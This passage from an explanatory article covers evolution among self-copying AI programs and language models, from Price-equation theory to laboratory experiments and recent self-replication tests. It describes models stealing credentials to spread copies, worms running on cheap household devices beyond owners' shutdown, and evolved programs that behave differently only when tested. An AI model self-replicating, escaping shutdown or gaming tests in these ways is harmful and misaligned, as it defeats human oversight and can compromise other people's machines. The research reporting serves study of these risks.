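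The same equation describes changes inside a single model. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to both natural selection and learning algorithms, with changes in the parameter values themselves in the second term, the transmission term. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats a model's possible answers as the population. Each answer has a fixed trait score, and training only changes how likely the model is to give it, so the transmission term is exactly zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change in the trait. The covariance is nonzero for any trait that correlates with success, whether or not the trait causes the success.

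Not everyone thinks the equation is useful. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield have called it a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the secret of winning is to score one more goal than the other side. Frank agrees that it is an identity, but argues that restating a quantity in another form can reveal relations that were hard to see. He also accepts that the equation can't be used to follow a population over many generations without added assumptions about what happens next.

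For AI copies, the Price equation would be most useful for separating the change due to selection from the change that occurs between parent and copy. An investigator could calculate both terms from the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose. If most of a population's gains came from the second term, the population would be redesigning itself, and controls on how copies spread would miss most of the change.

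The selection and transmission terms can also have opposite signs. In Frank (2011), *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, selection often improves a trait while errors in transmission degrade it, until the two balance. Suppose, for illustration, that one rewrite in 20 raises a copy's expected number of successors by 10%, six in 20 lower it by 10%, and the rest have no effect. Rewriting then lowers the population's average fitness by 2.5% per generation. When the trait is fitness itself, the gain from selection equals the variance in relative fitness. To offset this loss, the copies would have to differ in expected success with a standard deviation of about 16%.

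### How much of success is heritable

Animal breeders use a simpler equation that assumes the transmission part has no bias of its own:

R = h² × S

The response to selection is R = h²S. S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, and R is how far the next generation's average exceeds it. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between individuals that they pass on. For example, suppose the chosen agents finish ten more tasks per hundred than average and half of the differences are heritable. The next generation then finishes five more per hundred than the parents' generation averaged. Frank derives this equation from Price's by splitting each trait into a part that offspring inherit and a part that they don't.

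The heritability of a single result may be very low for AI agents. In the coding tests by Dan and colleagues, luck from run to run accounted for more than 200 times as much variance as the choice of scaffold. If copies differed only in scaffold and all attempted the same task, the heritability of success on that task would be about 0.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the copies succeed and only those make successors. The parents' success rate is 100%, which is 20 points above average, but the next generation gains only about 0.1 points because nearly all of the parents' advantage was luck.

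Judging each copy on 100 tasks would average out much of the luck and raise the heritability to roughly 32%, but each generation would take up to 100 times as long. If the same fraction of copies survived each time, the gain per generation would be only about eight times as large, according to the breeder's equation. Quick, noisy selection would therefore improve a population more per day than careful selection when copying takes few resources, although it would waste far more copies.

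Inexact copying also lowers heritability. A slope of 0.3 in the telephone chains of Perez and colleagues would reduce the response to selection to 30% of what exact copying would give.

### When copying is too inaccurate

If errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, a population loses its best variant even though that variant leaves the most successors. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the condition in the 1970s while studying how early self-copying molecules could have kept their information. The length of the message times the chance of an error in each part has to stay below the logarithm of the best variant's advantage. *Replicative Homeostasis III* gives it as a formula, which in slightly different letters is

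L × ε < ln(S)

L is the number of parts in the message, ε is the chance of an error in copying each part, and S is the number of successors the best variant leaves for each one left by the others (not the S in the breeder's equation). In other words, the chance of copying the whole message without error has to exceed 1/S.

If the best version of a 100-line instruction file leaves 1.5 times as many successors as the rest (S = 1.5), it persists only when at least two-thirds of its copies are perfect, which requires the chance of damaging any one line to stay below 0.4%. With S = 1.1, about 91% of copies have to be perfect. These values of S are illustrative. If rewriting the file did as much damage as an edit by the best models in the tests by Laban and colleagues (1.4%), only about a quarter of the copies would be perfect, and the best version would persist only if it left more than four times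 as many successors as the rest.

That comparison is pessimistic, because many changes in wording are harmless. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) show that the error threshold depends on this kind of redundancy and on how often later errors undo earlier ones. They also show that a population past the error threshold loses its best type but may survive with worse ones, whereas a population past the extinction threshold dies out because too many errors are lethal. As an illustration, if each agent started two successors and rewriting broke more than half of them, the population would eventually die out.

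Early life faced a problem that biologists call Eigen's paradox. *Hypercycle* explains that accurate copying needs complex machinery, complex machinery needs a long genetic message, and a long message needs accurate copying. AI agents don't face this problem because they can copy files exactly. The error threshold matters to them only if they choose to rewrite what they pass on or alter their own weights. In Hintze's experiments, altering their own weights led lineages to melt down, freeze or stall.

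### How many bits per generation?

Even perfect copying leaves selection with a speed limit, which information theory measures in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. To pick one of k equally likely possibilities takes log2(k) bits, so if selection keeps one copy in every k, it adds at most

log2(k) bits per generation

Keeping half the copies gives one bit, keeping one in eight gives three, and keeping one in a thousand gives about ten.

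The geneticist Motoo Kimura introduced this way of counting in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined the information in an adaptation as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. By this measure, a variant that goes from 1% of the population to all of it adds log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, however long it takes. Kimura estimated that the higher animals had gained about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

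A stricter version that became popular holds that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for it in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, drawing on a 1995 paper by Robert Worden. A later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, noted that Worden's result did not seem to agree with a computer simulation. The physicist David MacKay had already objected that the limit came from Worden's choice of model. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, Worden (2022) conceded that his argument was not a rigorous proof and that both men's results depended on their models, but he called MacKay's assumption about fitness "absurd".

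In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit that explains much of the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what drift and mutation alone would produce. The most information a population can gain per generation is proportional to its size times a measure of how much its members differ in fitness. The early limits hold when selection is strong and sweeps one variant to dominance. When selection acts weakly on many separate traits, a population of N individuals can gain up to N times as much for the same differences in fitness, because selection slightly shifts the odds for each trait and these shifts add up.

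How close AI copies could get to the higher rate probably depends on whether they combine text from one another. Hledík and colleagues review earlier work which found that populations exceed the strict limits mainly when they recombine their genes. A population that copies whole files is likely to stay closer to the strict limit.

That limit would be severe if selection had to produce all of an agent's text from scratch. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per character, so the 50 kilobytes of text that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive would hold about 50,000 bits. At one bit per generation and an illustrative one generation per hour, selection would need almost six years to specify that text.

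However, selection among AI copies never has to start from nothing, because the limit applies to the number of choices, regardless of the size of what is chosen. Choosing between two base models takes one bit, no matter how much better one of them is. The information in the better model came from its training.

*RoboPhD* (2026) shows how large the parts can be. It evolves agents that turn questions into database queries. After each round, a language model studies the results and writes new agents. The strongest agents came from instructing the model to examine the top performers and combine their best techniques into a new "super-tool". Selecting one such agent out of eight, for example, takes only three bits, but the agent may carry hundreds of lines of code that a model wrote and tested before selection acted on it.

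Ready-made parts can also help a population get past points where no single change helps. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a model in which the parts of a genome interact and evolution stops at such a point. In the extreme case, where every part affects every other, a genome of five million letters stops after only about 17 helpful mutations. Any further single change would do harm, so the genome looks finely tuned, though almost all of it is still random. By the same formula, an illustrative instruction file of 1,000 lines, each with four possible wordings, would stop improving after about eight changes. Without any interactions, about 750 lines would change before the file reached its best form. Real instruction files presumably lie between these extremes. A population that changed one line at a time could get stuck early,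 while a language model that rewrites a whole section can change many lines together.

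## What happened when self-copying programs and language models evolved in the laboratory?

Researchers have evolved self-copying programs in laboratories since the early 1990s. Their experiments give the best direct evidence of what selection does to software that copies itself imperfectly. In 2026 Hintze extended the experiments to language models.

### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to watch evolution without deciding in advance what would count as success. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of short programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for processor time and memory space, and copying errors and random bit flips alter them. Once they fill 80% of the memory, the system starts deleting some, and programs that cause errors get deleted sooner.

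Ray himself wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions run. In one case, a single mutation changed a marker inside a program, so that it measured its own length as 45 instructions and left its copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could run the copying routine of a full-length neighbour. In *parasites*, Ray (1996) estimates that they copied themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

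Programs of 79 instructions then appeared that resisted the parasites, and 51-instruction parasites later overcame this resistance. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine.

Selection in Tierra favoured only survival and copying, so the programs got better only at those. Ray had designed a special machine language because he expected almost any mutation to ordinary machine code to ruin a program. Even so, two populations died out after their programs had grown about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted", as error threshold theory would predict.

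Avida, a later system of the same kind, also rewarded programs for doing something besides copying. In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, gave programs extra processor time for carrying out any of nine logic operations on strings of bits. The simplest operation doubled a program's processor time. The hardest, EQU, which compares two strings and marks the positions where they agree, multiplied it by 32. The starting program could copy itself but could not perform any of the operations. Each population had 3,600 programs and ran for the equivalent of almost 16,000 generations.

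When all nine operations earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations (46%) evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 did, even though those populations tried more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When one or two simpler operations earned no reward, 124 of 360 populations (34%) evolved EQU, and the difference from 46% could be chance. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler operations, but not for any particular one.

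Lenski and colleagues also traced one population's ancestry mutation by mutation. The first program that performed EQU had 60 instructions, and deleting any one of 35 of them removed the ability. The last step was a single mutation. The mutation just before it had cut the program's fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried that earlier mutation without EQU. But when the researchers reversed it, the program lost EQU, so the harmful mutation had been a necessary step.

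This suggests that selection for survival alone can build a complicated ability in AI copies only if most of the steps towards it also help the copies survive, or if a language model writes many of the steps at once.

### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's group both started with a program that a person had written. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, instead filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In every round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair, ran the result for a limited time and cut it in two again. While it ran, a program could overwrite itself and its partner. Although nothing scored the programs, ones that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

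The researchers argued that these replicators came mostly from programs rewriting one another, and much less from lucky starting material or random mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover in the first 128 rounds, and takeovers were about as common without mutation as with it. Whether replicators arose also depended on the programming language. In a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose after billions of executions.

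Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, revised part of this account in *BFF*. They developed a test that could identify a replicator before it took over the soup. On average, they tested about 5 million programs from the soup before finding the first replicator. Drawing programs at random took 29 million tests, but only 450,000 when about half of the bytes were working instructions. Random search with a well-chosen mix of bytes therefore took fewer tests than searching the soup, but the replicators it produced could not spread, because a replicator spreads only by overwriting other programs.

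For AI agents, the spreading is the part that matters, since a person or a capable model could write the first replicator.

Selection can also shape what programs in a soup do besides copying. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started from 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, an old 8-bit processor. They split the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated it correctly for three test inputs was much more likely to run with a partner in that round, which gave it the chance to copy itself. A program that failed had a 30% chance of running with a partner.

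The first replicators to spread needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they took over, the number of solved polynomials fell. Later a more compact type displaced them. It needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved polynomials rose again. The compact type was also better at surviving mutations, so it displaced the first type even in soups without polynomials, though more slowly.

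The researchers then gave the whole population a single polynomial, so 32 times as many programs worked on each task. Such populations solved at most 15 of the simplest polynomials, and partial credit for near misses didn't help. The 32 groups did much better when one pairing in 20 drew its partner from anywhere in the population, because solutions to easy polynomials could move to groups with harder ones and serve as starting points. They did worse when half of all pairings did this. As in Avida, programs needed easier tasks to build on in order to solve hard ones.

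Cicala and colleagues found that programs can evolve to behave differently when tested, which bears on how well people can test evolving software. They penalized programs for the time they took on a test, and most lineages evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, however, programs evolved to stop early only during the test. They could detect the test by checking a part of the processor that held the test input then and zero the rest of the time. No one designed them to do this, but it evolved because it raised their chance of copying themselves.

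Populations that had copying built in solved more of the hard polynomials than those that had to evolve it. Programs that don't have to maintain their own copying code can use all their space for the task.

### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Hintze asked whether language models can evolve in the same sense, and began by separating the ways in which one could reproduce.

| Way of reproducing | What the child inherits | Where differences come from | Cost of one copy |
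| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | There are none | A file copy |
| Retraining from a genome | A text that contains the training program | The parent's errors in writing out the text | Training a small model |
| Using the weights as the genome | The weights, slightly altered | Random changes by a program that the parent writes | A file copy |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | The parent's errors in writing out the text | Billions of tokens and days on a graphics processor |
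| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | One fine-tuning run |

Other researchers had already shown that agents can copy a weight file. Hintze tested the three ways in the middle of the table. Most of the tests used models with 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, small enough to rebuild in every generation.

In retraining from a genome, a program that Hintze calls the box gives the parent model the prompt "Let there be life!", and the parent writes out a text, its genome. The box runs the genome as a computer program, which builds a new model and trains it on the genome until the new model can write the text from memory. The box then gives the new model the same prompt, and it writes the genome of the next generation. The genome therefore serves both as the instructions for building the child and as the text that the child learns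 to repeat. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed that self-reproducing machines use their instructions in the same two ways.

The box chooses each character with a fixed amount of randomness, so a model sometimes writes a wrong one. These errors are the mutations, and a model that has memorised its genome well makes fewer of them. The box handles every model the same way and never inspects the genomes. For safety, it runs each model without access to the network or to other models' files, which also prevents a child from copying its parent's weights.

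The first genome was 1,791 bytes long. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. The samples contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, and all the other offspring had fatal errors. In one, a misspelt file name kept the box from finding the new model. To test whether errors could be inherited, Hintze added about a kilobyte of comments, which a computer ignores when running a program. A spelling mistake in one comment then appeared in all 20 children of the model that carried it, and in all 20 offspring of one of those children.

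Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this genome and all the others Hintze evolved. Hintze also gave other models a description of the box and asked for a working genome. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but none of 18 smaller models did. When Hintze asked Opus 5.5 in the same way, the provider's content filter blocked the request, though the model had been writing genomes for Hintze as a coding agent.

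### Selection for better copying

Nearly every mutation to the first genome was fatal, so selection had little variation to act on. For the main experiment, Hintze deliberately built a poor replicator with a model of about 27,000 parameters. Its genome had 48 extra lines that together set the model's size and how it trained. An error in one of those lines changed a setting slightly without breaking the program. Only about 5.5% of the replicator's offspring were exact copies.

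The population had 100 places. In each generation, every model could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations, first to train itself and then to make offspring, each of which took one trillion. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box then pooled all the offspring and picked 100 at random for the next generation. Nothing measured quality, so selection was close to undirected.

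The population almost lost its ability to reproduce. With 24 offspring and a copy fidelity of 5.5%, an ancestor left about 1.3 exact copies on average, and in generations 1 to 3 only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. The population recovered because of two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which merged two of the 48 lines into nonsense and disabled both. The first mutation made the model slightly larger and let it train for longer. Of that model's 21 offspring, 12 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second mutation, one generation later, mainly made the model learn faster, and 21 of its 25 offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, copy fidelity averaged 92%, and all 88 models that could still reproduce descended from the one that had both mutations.

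Going from 2 exact copies to 12 is an advantage of about 5, on the same scale where file C's advantage was 0.5. A variant with that advantage would rise from 1% to 99% of a population in about five generations. The advantage could be that large only because the ancestor copied itself so badly. At 92% fidelity, even perfect copying would produce only about 9% more exact copies, so gains of this kind run out quickly. The result also comes from a single population.

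In an earlier experiment, Hintze selected parent models in proportion to how fast they trained, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that had lost its 48 settings took 99 of the 100 parent places because it barely trained at all, even though its fitness was zero. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

### A task, a story and a hundred facts

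Next Hintze put other content into the genomes and followed single lineages for hundreds of steps. At each step the parent's children competed and the best child replaced the parent, even if that child was worse than the parent. Hintze chose what "best" meant, so this was human-directed selection.

One genome carried the controller for a simple game in which an agent at the bottom of a small grid has to catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. The agent's sensors have a gap between them, so it can't distinguish the two at one glance and has to remember what it saw earlier. The controller is a line of 64 letters, each setting the agent's move and memory in one situation. A random controller handles about 47% of the trials correctly, and the best possible controller without memory handles 77.5%.

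A model that has memorised its genome would hardly ever vary the 64 controller letters. Hintze therefore had the genome train each child on versions of itself in which some of these letters were random. The child learned to write everything else accurately but to be uncertain about these 64. On average, an offspring changed about four of them, and 16 of every 20 offspring matched their parent everywhere else.

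The lineage started with a score of 0.475, beat the best memoryless controller within 8 steps, reached 0.9 at step 41, and had a perfect score at step 107. This took 75 minutes on one graphics processor. It is the clearest case so far of a self-copying language model adapting to a task, but the language model contributed little to the search. When Hintze ran the same procedure with an ordinary program that changed letters at random, 30 simulated lineages reached 0.95 after about 65 steps, while the model's lineage had reached 0.94 at step 55.

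Traits that did not affect selection got worse. In this lineage only the game score counted, so a mutation at step 2 that doubled the resources needed to make a copy carried no penalty. At step 97, the part of the genome that varied the letters damaged itself and could no longer produce three of the 12 letters it used.

The same thing happened in the other two lineages, which Hintze selected for accurate and efficient copying. One carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce as comments. Over 300 steps, the computing resources needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the lineage lost the model's attention layer, which relates different parts of a text. The story shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and drifted steadily from its original meaning. The other lineage carried 100 facts and could initially answer questions about all of them. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines contained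 errors, the lineage answered 84 questions, and no useful mutation had appeared.

These results illustrate drift in a lineage of AI copies. If an agent's instructions about safety or honesty did not affect how many copies it left, selection would not preserve them. Exact file copying would preserve them, but a lineage whose members rewrite their own text would gradually lose them, much as this lineage lost its facts.

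### When the weights are the genome

Training every child from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Hintze also tried having children inherit their parent's weights. The parent writes a short program that copies its weight file and changes a few weights at random. Each child inherits the weights but not the program's text, so it writes its own version.

The models had 10,761 weights and played the same block-catching game, starting with a score of 50%. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The highest rate changed about one weight per copy, and the lowest about one weight in every 30 copies. Selection for the game was strong, because each additional trial a model handled correctly raised its expected number of offspring by 20%. But average scores rose only to between 57% and 60% before stalling, and no population came close to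 a perfect controller.

The models' ability to reproduce also declined, and it declined faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations build up faster than selection can remove them. About 70% of the text each model had to write was copying code, so most mutations that had any effect damaged copying.

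Twelve populations at the highest rate survived by a different route. In each, mutated weights led the model to write two stray characters in the line of its program that alters the weights. The characters turned the rest of the line into a comment, which the computer ignores, so the model copied its weights exactly from then on. None of its children could carry a fatal new mutation, so this variant took over, and the population could no longer evolve. Hintze then ran 80 new populations in which any child identical to its parent got zero fitness, and all 80 died out.

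Hintze concludes that selection favours accurate copying and that a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero, so evolution in such models would tend to stop.

How far this applies to agents depends on what they vary. In the weight experiment, the same random changes affected both the copying code and the game controller. The lineage that succeeded at the game varied only 64 letters and kept the rest stable. An agent that copies its weights and scaffold exactly and edits only its instruction file has a similar separation, so meltdown seems less likely. Freezing could still happen, because if most rewrites of the file do harm, copies that stop rewriting it will leave more working descendants than those that continue.

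### Teaching a child

The models in those experiments had learned almost nothing except their own genome. Hintze's last experiment used a pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text. No genome could contain all that text, and the model has no access to it, so it can only pass on what it learned by generating text to train a child model.

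The model was far too small to compose a genome, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to write one out. When run, the genome has the parent model generate a large body of text. It then builds a child model of the same design with random weights and trains it to predict each next token with the same probabilities as the parent. The child also periodically trains on the genome.

The child learned to copy the genome much faster than it acquired its parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens, most of its offspring were working genomes and many were exact copies. After 2 billion tokens, the child had about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven standard tests. For example, on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, a child with a third of the margin would score 35%.

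More text might not close the gap. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the ceiling is uncertain. The child did best on text that resembled what its parent writes unprompted. Earlier studies found that models trained on other models' output similarly lose whatever is rare.

Hintze measured only one generation. If every generation kept a third of the margin, a grandchild would keep a ninth. Selection could only counter that loss if there were many children to choose from, and teaching each one is slow. A child taught with 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented professional graphics processor, or three on a consumer card. Hintze estimates that teaching 100 children with 10 billion tokens each would take one consumer card about four and a half years.

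Small models can evolve but can't do much, while capable models take too much computing to copy by teaching. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times the size of the one Hintze could copy. Cheaper hardware would narrow the gap. Hintze warns that someone could already select tiny replicators to attack a security weakness as easily as to catch blocks.

### Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy

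The fifth way of reproducing would avoid the main failure of each of the others. An agent would copy its weight file exactly, so the child would start with all the knowledge in its parent's weights. The agent would then fine-tune the child on training texts that the agent had inherited and altered. The differences would come from training, so few would be fatal, and each copy would require one fine-tuning run. Hintze did not test this method and considers it Lamarckian self-modification, no longer Darwinian evolution.

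Researchers have experimented with parts of this. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the adapters of several specialised models as their genes. The method starts with random mixtures of the models' weights, then repeatedly merges pairs, adds random changes and keeps the better results. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) evolves populations of adapters on a fixed base model, training the models against one another on reasoning problems. Hintze also cites *EvoMerge*, in which fine-tuning supplies the mutations.

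*Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method that represents all of each fine-tuned model's weights as one long list of numbers. The method combines and alters these lists to make new models, then scores each new model on a set of test questions before updating the population.

In these experiments, an outside program copies the models, and which ones stay depends on a score that people chose. Similarly, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves agents' code, a language model writes the changes but does not reproduce itself. The experiments are therefore human-directed selection, closer to Hintze's block-catching lineage than to the population of 100 that competed for a computing budget. They show that fine-tuned weights can supply variation that people can select on, but not what would happen if the models copied themselves and no one scored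 them.

To Hintze's knowledge, nobody has yet run a population of models that inherit and alter training texts and compete through them. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts can weaken a model's other skills, so such a lineage could lose abilities that don't affect selection, as the lineage with the 100 facts did.

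## Has selection among AI copies been seen outside the laboratory?

As of December 2026, no one has documented selection among AI copies outside the laboratory. In the experiments with Tierra, Avida and Hintze's language models, a person supplied the machines and kept the population running. Outside the laboratory, AI copies would have to find machines and hold on to them.

Tests support the claim that AI models can copy themselves. Nobody has documented a self-sustaining population of copies, so there is no evidence that such a population has evolved. News reports often blur the distinction between these claims. Some other real populations, including open models, chatbot personas and computer viruses, meet some of Lewontin's conditions.

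### What tests of self-copying have shown

By the end of 2024, researchers had built agents on models of about 70 billion parameters that could copy themselves onto other file systems. Doing this on unfamiliar machines was harder. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits replication into separate skills. The seven leading models it covered in 2025 were good at obtaining computing power, for example through a hosting company's website, but struggled to install themselves on the machines and keep their access. One task checks whether an agent's copy can itself make copies, which the definition of fitness also requires.

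In Palisade Research's May 2026 test, models carried out the steps of self-replication in sequence, producing a chain of three self-copies. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the models found weak web applications, stole credentials, transferred their own files and started new servers that could continue the attack. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and aimed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. The test therefore measured ability, not whether a model would try this unprompted or succeed against a defended network.

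### Anthropic's warning of October 2026

Large models need data centres, where their owners can find them and switch them off. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that this obstacle may soon matter less, because small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling in days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off. It could also work out how to run on unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware can't do.

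Their evidence came from several experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes another in which the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

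The experiment closest to replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. The researchers planted a worm on one machine. It had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

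The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits the researchers stated. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound on real-world success. The model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. The end-of-year date is a rough estimate.

The worm's files and a small model spread to the devices, but the model that did the reasoning stayed on a separate server. Without that server, the copies would presumably have stopped replicating, which would give each of them a fitness of zero. The setup is more like the agents that copy only their text and rent a model than like a model that copies itself.

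Critics in the press went further. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and that the programs had instructions to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School took the work as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Bonifacic (2026) argues in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* that the threat is less novel than it seems.

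Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not demonstrate a self-replicating model at large on real devices, but Zhou and Freeman did not claim that it had. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The disagreement is over the forecast, which depends on whether small models will improve on schedule and how many household devices are as open as the imitation ones. The experiments can't settle either point.

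Nolan reports a result that bears on heredity. When small models could leave notes for their successors, the success rate on the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in the best later generation. Unless copies with better notes also left more successors, this gain belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term.

### No known self-sustaining population

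No published report describes a self-sustaining population of AI copies, meaning one that replaces the copies it loses, on machines that nobody set aside for it, and keeps doing so after its makers stop helping. Such a population would have been difficult to sustain so far. Agents that rented a strong commercial model needed a steady income, and those models often stopped to ask permission before acting. Agents that ran their own weights needed expensive hardware.

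An undetected population is still possible. Ordinary deployment software also opens accounts, rents servers and copies files, and an investigator usually can't read an agent's files from outside. Hosting companies and companies that sell access to models are in the best position to notice such a population. A large population would be harder to miss. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one device would become more than a million in 60 days.

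Even such an outbreak would show only growth. Selection cannot act on identical copies. To show that the population had evolved, investigators would need samples from different times, a heritable difference between them, and evidence that this difference caused the newer version to spread. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman advise making systems harder to infect and also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". A population that lasted for years would have time to evolve.

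### The nearest real cases

Four existing populations come close in different ways.

| Population | Where differences come from | What a copy inherits | What decides which ones spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spore.fun agents | Changes to an agent's character text | Its parent's traits, with alterations | Traders who buy the agents' tokens |
| Open models | Fine-tuning, merging and compression | Most of its parent's weights | Developers who choose what to build on |
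| Chatbot personas | Rewording by users and models | A prompt | Users, and whether the text asks them to repost it |
| Computer viruses | Mostly edits by their authors | The code | Security software and the supply of open machines |

#### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, a project that began in December 2024, tried to let AI agents evolve in the open. Its agents run on language models inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Each agent controls its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. It issues a crypto token and has to cover its costs with what the token earns. An agent that earns enough can create offspring, which inherit its traits with some changes, and an agent that can't cover its costs is supposed to die.

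In their 2025 case study *Spore in the Wild*, Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong tracked the agents' behaviour and lines of descent, much as a zoologist observes animals in the field. In principle, the design meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, because the agents differ, offspring resemble their parents, and the agents' earnings determine how many offspring they have.

Fitness is probably the weakest part of the case for selection. The price of a new crypto token depends heavily on publicity and timing, which have very little to do with the agent's text. A few tokens also tend to attract most of the money, and such uneven success makes a helpful change much less likely to last. Offspring could also do well because traders had heard of the parent, a kind of inheritance that would not make the agents more capable.

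Showing that the agents had adapted would require evidence that later ones earned more because of something in the text they inherited, rather than, for example, because the crypto market rose. Hu and Rong ask whether systems like this could achieve open-ended evolution, but leave the question open. Open-ended evolution is the continuing production of new forms, which Tierra and Avida failed to sustain.

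People also partly direct the selection. They wrote the rules and built the platform, and traders choose tokens, though no trader chooses the direction of the population. If people lost interest, the agents would lose their income.

#### Family trees of open models

The largest population with recorded ancestry is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million of its models and linked fine-tuned models to the ones they came from. The resulting families ranged from tiny to very large. The researchers compared related models using their metadata and model cards, the pages that document each model.

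Models from the same family resembled one another more than unrelated models did, so traits were inherited. But siblings, two models made from the same parent, tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. Ordinary copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because each sibling changes separately. If each child differs from its parent in a random 10% of its traits, two siblings will differ from each other in nearly 20%.

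Laufer and colleagues explain the pattern by changes that are both fast and directed. Suppose that every child that changes a trait changes it in the same way, and that a share m of children do so. A child then differs from its parent with probability m, and from its sibling with probability

2 × m × (1 − m)

Siblings differ less often than parent and child only when m, the chance that a child differs from its parent, is above one half. At m = 0.7, parent and child differ 70% of the time and siblings 42%. This simple model leaves out other causes of similarity between siblings, such as one developer uploading several versions of an AI model with nearly the same card.

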